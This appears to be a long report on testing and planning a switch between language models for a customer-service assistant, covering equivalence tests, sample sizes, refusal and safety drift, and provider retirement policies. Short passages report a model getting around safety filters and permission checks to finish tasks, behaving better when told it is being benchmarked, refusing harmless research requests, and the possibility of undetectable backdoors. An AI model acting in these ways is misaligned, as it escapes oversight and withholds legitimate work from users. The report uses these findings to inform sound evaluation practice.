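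A deployer can't go back to the old model once the provider shuts it down. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that GPT-4-32k would shut down on June 6, 2025. Tursio moved from that model to GPT-4.5-preview, but in April 2025 OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4.5-preview would shut down on July 14. Tursio lost access to both models within 38 days.

The shop therefore has to plan backwards from the shutdown date. If it needs two weeks to adapt the prompt and 48 days for a small release, it has to start at least nine weeks before the old model is shut down, and earlier if it wants time to go back and try again. After the shutdown, it can fall back only on its own staff or on another current model, which it would have to test in the same way.

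## How many test cases a claim of equivalence needs

In the furniture shop's comparison on 200 cases, the new model failed 8 cases that the old one passed and passed 12 that the old one failed. McNemar's test gives p = 0.50, meaning that if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. This is no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the models are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the pass rate runs from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 6.4. At 2,000 conversations a day, a loss of two points would mean 40 more failures a day.

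A small test rarely finds a difference even when one exists, so finding none is weak evidence of equivalence. Researchers often overlook this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all relied on a non-significant result. Micheloud and Held (2022), in *The replication of equivalence studies*, describe a cancer study that found no significant effect and a replication that also found none, which the replication team counted as a success. Micheloud and Held tested the original data and could not rule out a large effect (p = 0.14).

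### Two one-sided tests

No test can show that two models are exactly equal, but a test can rule out differences above a chosen size. The standard procedure, called two one-sided tests, comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one:

1. Before testing, the shop chooses an equivalence margin *m*, the largest difference it will treat as no difference.
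2. It runs both models on the same cases and calculates the change in the pass rate, with a 90% confidence interval.
3. It declares the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*.

Checking the interval is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss of *m* or more and one to rule out a gain of *m* or more. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) shows that neither test needs the stricter limit that is usual when running two tests, because both must succeed. If the new model is worse by exactly *m*, the shop wrongly concludes that the models are equivalent only if the first test succeeds, which happens 5% of the time.

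The shop's 90% interval runs from −1.7 to +5.7 points, so it can't claim equivalence within two points. The interval is more than seven points wide and the permitted range is four, so 200 cases could not have shown equivalence with this much disagreement between the models.

### Why non-inferiority is usually enough

The shop wouldn't mind a better model, so it mainly wants to know that the new one isn't worse by more than the margin, which is called non-inferiority. Only the lower end of the interval matters for this, and −1.7 is above −2, so the shop can claim non-inferiority. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this kind of test when a new model has some other advantage, such as a lower cost, as in many migrations.

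That result is fragile. Even if the two models were equally good, a test of this size would succeed only about 23% of the time, so the shop was lucky. The result would fail under the stricter rule in the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which uses 95% intervals, because the lower end of the interval would be −2.4.

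Equivalence is the right standard when a change in either direction would be a problem. If the assistant starts granting more refunds, the shop loses money, and if it grants fewer, customers complain. A deployer checking whether a host serves an unaltered copy of an open-weight model should also test for equivalence, since even an unexpected improvement means something is different.

### The number of cases depends on churn

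To plan a test, the shop needs to know how much the result will vary by chance. It can score each case as +1 if only the new model passes, −1 if only the old one passes, and 0 if their results match. The average score is the change in the pass rate, δ. The squared score is 1 when the results differ and 0 when they match, so its average is the share of cases where the results differ, which is the churn, p_d. The variance of the scores is therefore p_d − δ². If the models have the same pass rate, δ is 0 and the variance equals the churn.

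Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses this to calculate how many cases a test needs:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d / m²

The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error limit, and 0.842 to 80% power. With churn of 12%, a margin of two percentage points requires 1,855 cases. A margin of one point requires 7,420, because halving the margin quadruples the number of cases.

The formula doesn't include the difficulty of the cases. A case that both models fail scores 0, just like a case that both pass. In the public test results that Singh collected, models got 37% of questions right on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 49% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. But compressing a model typically changed the outcome on only 4.8% of GPQA questions and 14.0% of MMLU questions. The harder test therefore needs 749 questions for a margin of two points, and the easier one needs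 2,164.

The shop needs far fewer test cases if it runs both models on the same ones. At the typical accuracy in Singh's data, it would need 1,855 cases, compared with 7,722 per model if it tested each model on different cases.

The formula also makes it easy to design a test that proves little. Suppose the new model does five points worse on 400 refund cases. If the shop adds 1,600 parcel questions that both models always answer correctly, the overall loss shrinks to one point and churn also falls, so the new model will probably pass. The European Medicines Agency similarly warns drug companies that a test insensitive to differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which helps a company that wants to claim equivalence.

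### The power is lower than stated

With 1,855 cases, an equivalence test has about 60% power when the models are equally good, not the 80% Singh states. The test consists of two one-sided tests, and both must pass. Each fails 20% of the time, one when the new model happens to look too bad and the other when it happens to look too good. They never fail together, so the equivalence test fails 40% of the time. In the appendix on the method, Singh justifies the value 1.645 but doesn't discuss the chance that both tests pass.

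Lakens's formula allows each test to fail only 10% of the time, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282. The shop then needs about 2,570 cases for a margin of two points and 10,280 for one point.

Singh's figures are correct for non-inferiority, where only one test has to succeed, so most deployers can use them as they are. But Singh's statement that detecting a difference takes more cases than showing equivalence is true only if "equivalence" means non-inferiority. An ordinary two-sided test with 80% power to detect a two-point difference needs about 2,355 cases, which is more than the 1,855 for non-inferiority but fewer than the 2,570 for equivalence.

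### When one model really is better

All these figures assume that the models are equally good. If the new model is one point worse and the margin is two points, the true change is only one point from the limit. When the models differ, the shop has to replace *m* in the formula with the distance between the true change δ and the nearer limit, and use p_d − δ² for the variance. The table gives the number of cases for 80% power with churn of 12% and a margin of two points.

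| True change in pass rate | Cases for non-inferiority | Cases for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 824 | 7,413 |
| 0.5 points better | 1,187 | 3,351 |
| None | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 0.5 points worse | 3,297 | 3,351 |
| 1 point worse | 7,413 | 7,413 |
| 1.5 points worse | 29,621 | 29,621 |

A deployer that expects a small improvement can therefore show non-inferiority with fairly few test cases. If it expects the new model to score a point lower in return for a lower price, it needs either thousands of cases or a wider margin.

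Some churn comes only from randomness in the answers, so a deployer with few cases can run each one several times and compare the average pass rates. Suppose both models have a 95% chance of passing each case. Single runs would show churn of 9.5%, and the shop would need 1,469 cases for a two-point margin. If it ran each case five times, it would need only 294 cases, but almost the same number of answers. Singh sets out the mathematics for repeated runs but hasn't tried it. Repetition doesn't help where the models reliably disagree, and the 294 cases still have to represent what customers ask.

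### What public test results show

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from published records of individual answers. Each compared a model with a compressed copy of it on one task. The models had 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, on high-school geography, the copy got 17% of the questions wrong that the original had got right, and the same number right that the original had got wrong.

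A test for a difference and a test for equivalence can each succeed or fail, which gives four possible results. Singh's counts imply this breakdown for a margin of two points:

| Result | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, no significant difference | 110 | 6% |
| Equivalent, but significantly different | 11 | 1% |
| Significantly different, not shown to be equivalent | 379 | 22% |
| Neither | 1,207 | 71% |

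In the 11 comparisons in the second row, the difference is probably real but smaller than two points. Most of the comparisons were too small to settle the question. The comparisons come from copies submitted to a public leaderboard and from one company's releases, so they don't show how compression affects models in general.

Singh also checked published claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. None of the 16 eligible claims stated a margin in advance, so readers can't tell what the claims meant by equivalence. The claims also came without the answers to individual questions, which readers would need to calculate churn. Five gave too little information to assess. Ten of the other 11 used enough questions for a two-point margin, even with the larger constant for equivalence, if churn is estimated from similar models. The remaining claim, in the paper that introduced the compression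 method GPTQ, used 1,838 questions, which is nearly enough by Singh's formula but too few with the larger constant at any typical level of churn.

Choosing between two compressed copies can be harder than comparing one with the original. Singh compressed a 7-billion-parameter model with two methods and tested both versions on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their average scores were 0.58 points apart, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. In five of eight such comparisons, using a different random sample of text for the compression changed which method did better. So when a deployer compares copies from two hosts, a half-point difference in score may be due to chance.

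### Scoring has to stay the same

A change in scoring can have a much larger effect than any reasonable margin. Singh scored one small model's answers to 1,000 school mathematics problems with two standard programs for extracting the final number. The model got 23.2% with the stricter program, which rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. The same answers got 56.6% with the other program. The shop should therefore choose strict or loose scoring to match its product before it compares the models, and score both models the same way.

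### Migrations between different models

Singh's data cover only compressed copies. Two separately trained models, or two generations of one developer's models, probably disagree on more cases, so a migration should need a larger test. Xu and Wu studied OpenAI upgrades on benchmarks they had chosen to reveal changes, and found that the pass rates of 12% to 24% of items changed by at least 20 points. If churn is 25%, a test with a margin of two points needs 3,865 cases to show non-inferiority and about 5,350 to show equivalence.

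The shop can estimate churn from a small trial. Its 200 cases showed churn of 10%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 7% to 15%. It would therefore need between 1,100 and 2,300 cases to show non-inferiority within two points, and should plan for the higher number.

A deployer that can't collect enough test cases for its chosen margin can choose a wider one before the test, or report the confidence interval without claiming that the models are equally good. With 200 cases and churn of 10%, the smallest margin that gives a non-inferiority test 80% power is about 5.6 points.

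### Who should set the margin

Choosing the margin means deciding how much harm to accept, so statistics alone can't determine it. In 2005 the European Medicines Agency told drug companies to justify each margin on clinical and statistical grounds, and said no single rule could cover every situation. For the shop, the person responsible for refunds and complaints is better placed to choose the margin than an engineer who wants to finish the migration or a provider who wants to sell the new model.

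One way to choose the margin is to compare costs. Suppose each failed conversation costs the shop $5 in staff time and the new model saves $150 a day. With 2,000 conversations a day, each percentage point increase in the failure rate costs $100, so the saving covers an increase of up to 1.5 points. That is an upper limit, because the calculation omits the harm to customers who get a wrong answer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of two points for accuracy but recommends a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a review.

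Researchers have used several other grounds:

- **A service commitment.** *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) prefers a margin based on a service agreement or known measurement noise to a round number.
- **A difference that is known to matter.** *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses three points, which is less than the 5.2 points gained by moving from a model with 3 billion parameters to one with 7 billion.
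- **Part of an existing benefit.** *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) allows a loss of up to half the improvement that an established method provides, or twice the measurement noise if that is larger. If the shop's current model beats a much cheaper one by six points, this rule would allow a loss of three.
- **What the test can detect.** *CoVeR* (2026) set a margin of two points, close to the smallest difference its tests could detect. On one set of questions, it couldn't establish non-inferiority within one point.

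The last of these is the weakest for a deployer. Lakens accepts it for psychologists who have no practical grounds for a margin, but the shop has such grounds. If it based the margin on its 200 cases, it would accept a loss of 5.6 points simply because it hadn't collected more cases.

Whatever its reasons for choosing a margin, the shop has to choose it before seeing the results, because a slightly different margin can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

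Small losses can also add up over repeated migrations. If three successive models each score 1.5 points lower than the one before, each is within a two-point margin of its predecessor, but the third is 4.5 points worse than the original. The shop can prevent this by also comparing each new model with the original model's saved results.

### Several requirements at once

The shop may want the new model to match the old one on refund decisions, explanations of the returns policy, output format and transfers to staff. If the shop switches only when the model passes all four tests, it doesn't need a stricter error limit for each test, for the same reason that the two one-sided tests don't. But requiring four passes makes the shop more likely to reject a model that does match the old one.

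If the measures are independent, the chance of passing every test is the product of the chances of passing each one, as *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) sets out. Four tests with 80% power each would all pass only 41% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all four, each test needs about 95% power. With churn of 12% and a margin of two points, that raises the requirement from 1,855 cases to about 3,170 for non-inferiority, and from 2,570 to about 3,820 for equivalence. The same cases can be used for all four measures. The measures are often related, since a model that misreads an order may get both the refund and the explanation wrong. The shop would then need somewhat fewer cases.

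The error limit must be stricter if the shop wants to make a separate claim for each test that succeeds, because more tests mean more chances of a false claim. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* corrected for testing four model sizes, and the non-inferiority tests for two of them narrowly failed, each with p = 0.051.

Testing each kind of customer separately takes many more cases, because each group needs its own. If the shop wants to show non-inferiority within two points for each of five product lines, with 12% churn in each, it needs 5 × 1,855 = 9,275 cases, and more if all five tests must succeed together. An overall test needs fewer cases but can miss a serious failure. If 1% of cases concern recalled furniture and the new model gets every one of them wrong, the overall pass rate falls by at most one point, which is within the margin.

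## Differences that a test suite cannot rule out

Even a large, well-designed comparison covers only part of what a product does. The argument that a new model can pass the whole suite and still behave differently in important ways has four premises:

1. The suite contains only some of the inputs that customers will send.
2. It scores only some of the properties that matter, such as whether the refund amount is right.
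3. It runs under only some of the conditions the product will meet, such as short conversations.
4. Changing the model can change its behaviour on anything the suite leaves out.

The first three are true of any test suite, but the fourth is an empirical claim. How much the furniture shop should worry about it depends on how often such changes happen and how large they are.

### Failures too rare for the sample

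Suppose the new model passes all of *n* independent cases. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing every case is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. The deployer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

So 3,000 clean cases still allow one failure in 1,000. For the shop, that would mean two failures a day. A service with five million chats a month, about the size of Verint's, could have 5,000 failures a month, and would need 15 million clean cases to show that it has fewer than one a month. A sample big enough to compare average scores is usually far too small to rule out rare failures.

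The rule also assumes that the cases are a random sample of what customers ask and that the shop notices every failure. If the model always answers a given case the same way, running 300 cases ten times each gives no more information than running them once, and the limit on the failure rate is 1%. If the grader catches only one failure in five, the limit after 3,000 clean results is 0.5%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a partial remedy. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet, and extrapolate from the riskiest questions. If *p* is that probability, their score for a question is

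ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The riskiest question's score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest customer message in 100 produces an unauthorised refund 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. Extending the line gives about 0.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, about a third of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts depend heavily on which questions are in the sample, because the method fits the line to only the ten riskiest. Most of the experiments used log probabilities. Without them, the shop would need thousands of answers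 to each question to estimate a probability of 0.1%.

### Suites built around the old model

Many test cases start as complaints. When the old model refunds a delivery fee by mistake, for example, someone adds the case to the suite and edits the prompt until the model passes. After two years, the suite covers the old model's weaknesses thoroughly, but it may contain few cases that are hard for the new model.

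How much this matters depends on whether different models make the same mistakes. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Even pairs of models that both got more than 60% right gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate or come from the same developer.

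These findings are compatible because two models can share many mistakes while each makes some of its own. An old test suite should therefore be more useful for an update from the same developer than for a switch to a rival's model, but it will tend to miss the mistakes that only the new model makes.

Testing only the cases on which the old model was least confident may miss mistakes that the new model introduces. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested this approach and several alternatives on six model updates and six benchmarks, and found that the old model's confidence alone didn't explain which cases got worse. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better for harder mathematics and code. A random sample of recent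 conversations is a simpler way to find new mistakes, since nobody has selected the cases with the old model in mind.

### Properties that the suite doesn't score

A model can keep or improve its accuracy while other properties change, such as how often it refuses requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one about a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated microbe. Each version was run five times. The table shows how often three successive Claude Opus models refused.

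| Version of the task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Most sensitive | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A biology company that moved from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would have noticed almost no difference. After the next update, the model would have refused most of the company's legitimate requests, and a refusal at one step can stop an automated research process. All three versions would have scored perfectly on a safety test that contained only the most sensitive tasks.

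But refusals don't always increase. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour was more stable within a model family than between families. For example, small Llama models refused 6.6% of harmless requests in one generation and 8.6% in a later one. Hosted models may not be as stable, because their providers can add or change filters. Weidener and colleagues suspect that a filter produced many of the Claude refusals, because nearly all of them gave the same kind of reason.

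Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how many properties can move in one update. The two products share the same weights but have different safeguards. The new model outperformed its predecessor on most capability tests, while its other results were mixed. Anthropic took these measurements without the extra safeguards it uses in production:

| Measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
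|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests handled safely | 97.1% | 94.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.03% | 0% |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| Opposing political requests treated even-handedly | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Bias test, correct when the text contains the answer | 84.1% | 89.9% |

The fall in the first row means that the share of unsafe responses nearly doubled, from 2.9% to 5.3%. Anthropic grades this test strictly and notes that many of the flagged answers discouraged the user while still giving practical details. In Anthropic's own chat product, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, 99.5% of the new model's responses were safe. A deployer that calls the model directly doesn't get that prompt and has to write its own.

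Deployers also can't rely on one safety score to predict another. A company that switched from Claude Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 would have seen refusals of malicious coding requests rise from 83.6% to 90.3%, but safe handling of single harmful requests fall from 96.3% to 94.7%.

The new model also declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. If the shop counted only right answers, it would record an improvement, even though more customers would get false information. Anthropic also reports that the model more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low.

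Some specialised uses depend on still other properties. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested whether three successive Llama models could reproduce the relationships between people's answers to pairs of survey questions. The two older models got the direction of the relationship right for 13 of 14 pairs, and the newest for only 10. A difference of three pairs could easily be chance, but a market-research company has no reason to assume from this result that a newer model is better at this task.

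Cost can also fall. Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on coding tasks at about half the cost per task. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the next version had a lower price per token and was up to 30% faster. The shop should still measure the cost on its own cases, because cost also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

### Conditions that the suite leaves out

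Most of the shop's saved cases are probably single messages, but customers often explain a problem bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on tasks that a simulated user either stated in full at the start or revealed over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then stuck to the wrong answer. The same could happen when a customer asks for a refund and only later mentions that the table arrived broken.

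*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to misunderstandings between user and model, not to a lack of ability in the models. The researchers reduced the drop by having another component rewrite the user's messages as complete instructions. If this explanation is right, the shop may be able to fix the problem without changing models, but it would still need long test conversations to discover it.

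A model's score on single messages can be a poor guide to its behaviour in long conversations, as results from Anthropic's 2026 models show. Mythos 5 had the highest score of five models on single messages about suicide and self-harm, with 99.7% safe answers, but the lowest in long conversations on the same subject, with appropriate behaviour in 54%. Opus 5 scored 99.3% and 69%. The margins of error for the long conversations are between 9 and 14 percentage points, so the change in ranking may be chance, but the drop in scores is much too large for that. Having more chances to fail doesn't explain the drop either, since ten independent answers that are each safe 99.3% of the time would all be safe 93% of the time, well above Opus 5's 69%.

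A model that can use tools may fail in rare ways that do more damage than a bad answer. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model got around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test of 3,000 responses would have only a 26% chance of including one.

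Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and this too can change between versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut the share of runs with an improper shortcut from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

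The shop can add cases for each condition, but the combinations multiply. Five product lines, two languages, three conversation lengths, and runs with and without tools make 60 combinations. If the shop divides 3,000 cases equally among them, each combination gets 50, and one that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate of 6%.

### Why equal scores allow different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) offers a general explanation. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. Similarly, the pairs (3, 7) and (6, 4) both satisfy the equation x + y = 10, so no test of the sum can distinguish them, even though their values of x differ.

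D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model several times on the same data, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. The resulting models had nearly the same held-out scores but performed differently on tests of other requirements. This happened in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

Underspecification can give each model a different fault, whereas faults that come from the training data tend to recur across models. For example, one model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Any model trained to score well on the same pictures would tend to learn the same shortcut, so finding it in one model would be a reason to check for it in the next.

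The experiments involved models trained in almost the same way. Two companies' language models also have different training data and designs, so they could differ even more, but the theory can't predict by how much. Yang and Wang measured the consequences for essay marking by having eight language models mark the essays from a trial of a school reading programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 using the original human markers' scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 using the models' scores. The model that agreed best with the human markers did not produce the estimate closest to theirs.

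In a simulation by Yang and Wang, two labellers were each about 94% accurate, but one mostly missed side effects among patients who took a new drug and the other mostly missed them among patients who didn't. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. The first labeller's labels gave an estimate of 0.37, and the second's gave 1.43. A third labeller, only 85% accurate but with random errors, gave 0.62, which was closer to the true effect than the first labeller's estimate.

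D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour the product needs, and describe three kinds of stress test that the shop could use:

- **Stratified tests** compare results between groups, such as customers who write in English and in German.
- **Shifted tests** change the inputs as a whole, for example by adding the spelling mistakes that people make on their phones.
- **Contrastive tests** change one detail at a time. A different customer name shouldn't affect a refund, but a purchase date just outside the refund period should.

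Stress tests cover only requirements that somebody has thought of. Testing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious developer can plant behaviour in a model that no practical number of queries would reveal.

### When testing is enough

Companies update complex software every day without tests that prove the new version equivalent to the old one. But a programmer can usually see which parts of the code have changed and concentrate the tests there, while a deployer that swaps models cannot. Small changes to the input can also matter more with a model than with ordinary software, as when Acharyya and colleagues slightly reworded a question.

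A second reply is that many uses need only a limit on the failure rate. With the costs used to set the shop's margin, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cancel about 7% of the new model's savings. The shop can accept that rate without knowing what the failures will be. The reply is weaker where a single failure, such as telling a parent that a recalled cot is safe, can do serious harm.

The third and strongest reply is that a deployer can rely less on the model by narrowing the task and checking the output. If the shop's code blocks any refund larger than the amount the customer paid, that failure can't happen with any input or any future model. If the model only sorts messages into four categories, it can't insult a customer. But the code can't check whether a refund within the limit was justified, and in an open conversation there may be no simple rule to check. Releasing the new model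 in stages limits the damage from some of the remaining failures.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors cannot understand a system from its answers alone because there are too many possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors with the weights can search for failures more efficiently, study the model's internal workings, and use further training to reveal hidden abilities. Information about the training data and the developer's own tests would help them decide where to look.

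Casper and colleagues also object that black-box tests can't separate a model from the filters around it. Weidener and colleagues, for example, couldn't establish whether the model or a filter caused the Opus refusals. An auditor who wants to know why the refusals increased needs more access. The biology company mainly needs to know that its requests no longer work, so it should test the model and filters together. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly supports black-box audits, calling them the minimum because they examine how the system actually behaves.

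Casper and colleagues' objections matter most when someone needs assurance about rare, hidden or deliberately planted behaviour. They matter less for the shop's routine parcel questions, where a limit on the failure rate is enough. More access wouldn't prove two models equivalent either, but it would give an auditor better ways to look for differences. The shop can't get the weights of a closed model, but it can read what the developer publishes about its own tests. In its system card, for example, Anthropic discloses the model's weaker handling of single harmful requests and advises developers who use the model directly to add their own safety instructions.

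## What contracts and procurement rules secure

The furniture shop can't learn everything it needs to know by testing, because some of it happens on the provider's side. A contract can oblige the provider to warn the shop before a change, keep the old model running for a while, or hand over its records. But most small deployers accept the provider's standard terms without negotiating and rely on its published policy for retiring models.

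### How much notice providers give

The table draws on OpenAI's deprecations page, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's release notes for the Gemini API, and the lifecycle page of Google Cloud, which sells Gemini models through a separate service. It takes Google's latest notices from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints them.

| Service | Minimum notice | What happens to later requests | Example |
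|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | They fail | GPT-5, June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail | Claude Opus 4.5, November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027 |
| Gemini API | An earliest shutdown date for stable models, but no notice period | Google often sends them to a newer model | Gemini 4 Argon, December 1 to 15, 2026 |
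| Google Cloud | Google announces the date after it releases the next stable version, and blocks new access a month before retirement | They fail | Gemini 2.0 Flash, retired June 1, 2026 |

Customers do not always get the stated minimum notice before a model is shut down. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. That is half the minimum for generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason on its page.

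The policies also change. An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page set the usual minimum notice at six months and gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year away. The current minimum is 60 days, and the dates now appear under the heading "Tentative retirement date". A deployer that planned around the older policy probably has no claim for the missing four months of notice unless its contract repeated the promise.

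Anthropic still says it won't retire a new model for about a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came out in November 2026 and will stay available until at least November 9, 2027. A deployer that picks an older model gets less protection. The earliest retirement date for Claude Haiku 4.5 was October 15, 2026, so Anthropic could announce its retirement at any time and shut it down 60 days later.

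Google's practice on the Gemini API is harder to plan for. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on August 13, 2026, at an introductory price meant to last until December 31. Eight weeks later, on October 8, it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no earlier warning in its release notes. In September, Google wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay until further notice. On November 2 it deprecated two of them, and on December 1 it began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the newer model's prices.

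When Google reroutes requests, the shop's assistant keeps running, but on a model the shop may never have tested. When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, the assistant stops, which is worse for customers that day but hard for the shop to overlook. A shop whose assistant can issue refunds may prefer that it stop. Rerouting can also break the application, since Google warns that the move from Gemini 2.5 Pro changes how the model handles tool calls and removes some settings. Google also warns that Gemini 4 Carbon may use more tokens than Gemini 4 Argon on complex tasks, which raises the cost and slows the answer.

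Retirement dates also depend on where the deployer buys the model. On November 16, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began rerouting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed the model as supported. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude, and Microsoft does the same for OpenAI's models. In June 2025, some models on Microsoft's service had a retirement date but no deprecation period before it. Anthropic sends its retirement emails only to customers of its own Claude API and tells cloud customers to look up the dates themselves.

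Customers have trouble reading these schedules. One asked in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* why Google had announced a shutdown date of October 20, 2026 for the model on one service but no date on the other. Another, in *Clarification needed*, quoted an OpenAI notice that named only the dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini and asked whether the alias would keep working. OpenAI's page now lists both names, with a shutdown date one day later than the one in the notice. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, several customers reported errors from a model that Google had promised to keep available until October 16, 2026. Their posts don't establish whether the errors came from a fault or from a decision by Google.

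Advance notice helps less if the recommended successor is soon retired too. In August 2026, OpenAI was still telling users of its older image models to move to gpt-image-2. On November 10 it announced that gpt-image-2 would shut down in February 2027, so customers who had followed the advice had to migrate twice within months. The successor may also lack something the deployer needs. A company that had to keep its data in Canada wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that none of the recommended replacements seemed to run there. Google Cloud added one on November 9, but the old model had been due to enter a restricted phase in October.

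### What happens when a model is retired

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how deployers respond to these notices by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program) that moved an application off a retired model. Kim found 5,139 commits that matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down. An estimated 82% of those migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%).

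The share of late migrations was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 66% for OpenAI's. It was 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which the company closed after a year's notice. Kim concludes that migrations are late less often when notice is longer. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of commits.

The 13% comes from one retirement and is probably too low. OpenAI closed the Assistants API on August 26, 2026, and Kim's data end in September, so the data cover only about a month of late migrations. Across all the retirements, only 27% of late fixes arrived within a month of the shutdown. If the same holds here, the final share of late fixes would be over a third, still well below the shares for shorter notices. But moving off the Assistants API means rewriting code instead of changing a name, and developers may have started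 earlier because the job was bigger.

The other retirements don't form a clear pattern. Among OpenAI models with about six months' notice, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%. Across 13 retirements, Kim finds a correlation of −0.53 between notice and late migration, with a p-value of 0.06. Without the Assistants API, the correlation weakens to about −0.3 across the 11 other retirements for which Kim lists both figures. A second analysis, of individual commits, gives a p-value below 0.001. It accounts for multiple commits from the same project, but not for the shared notice period among all commits about the same retirement.

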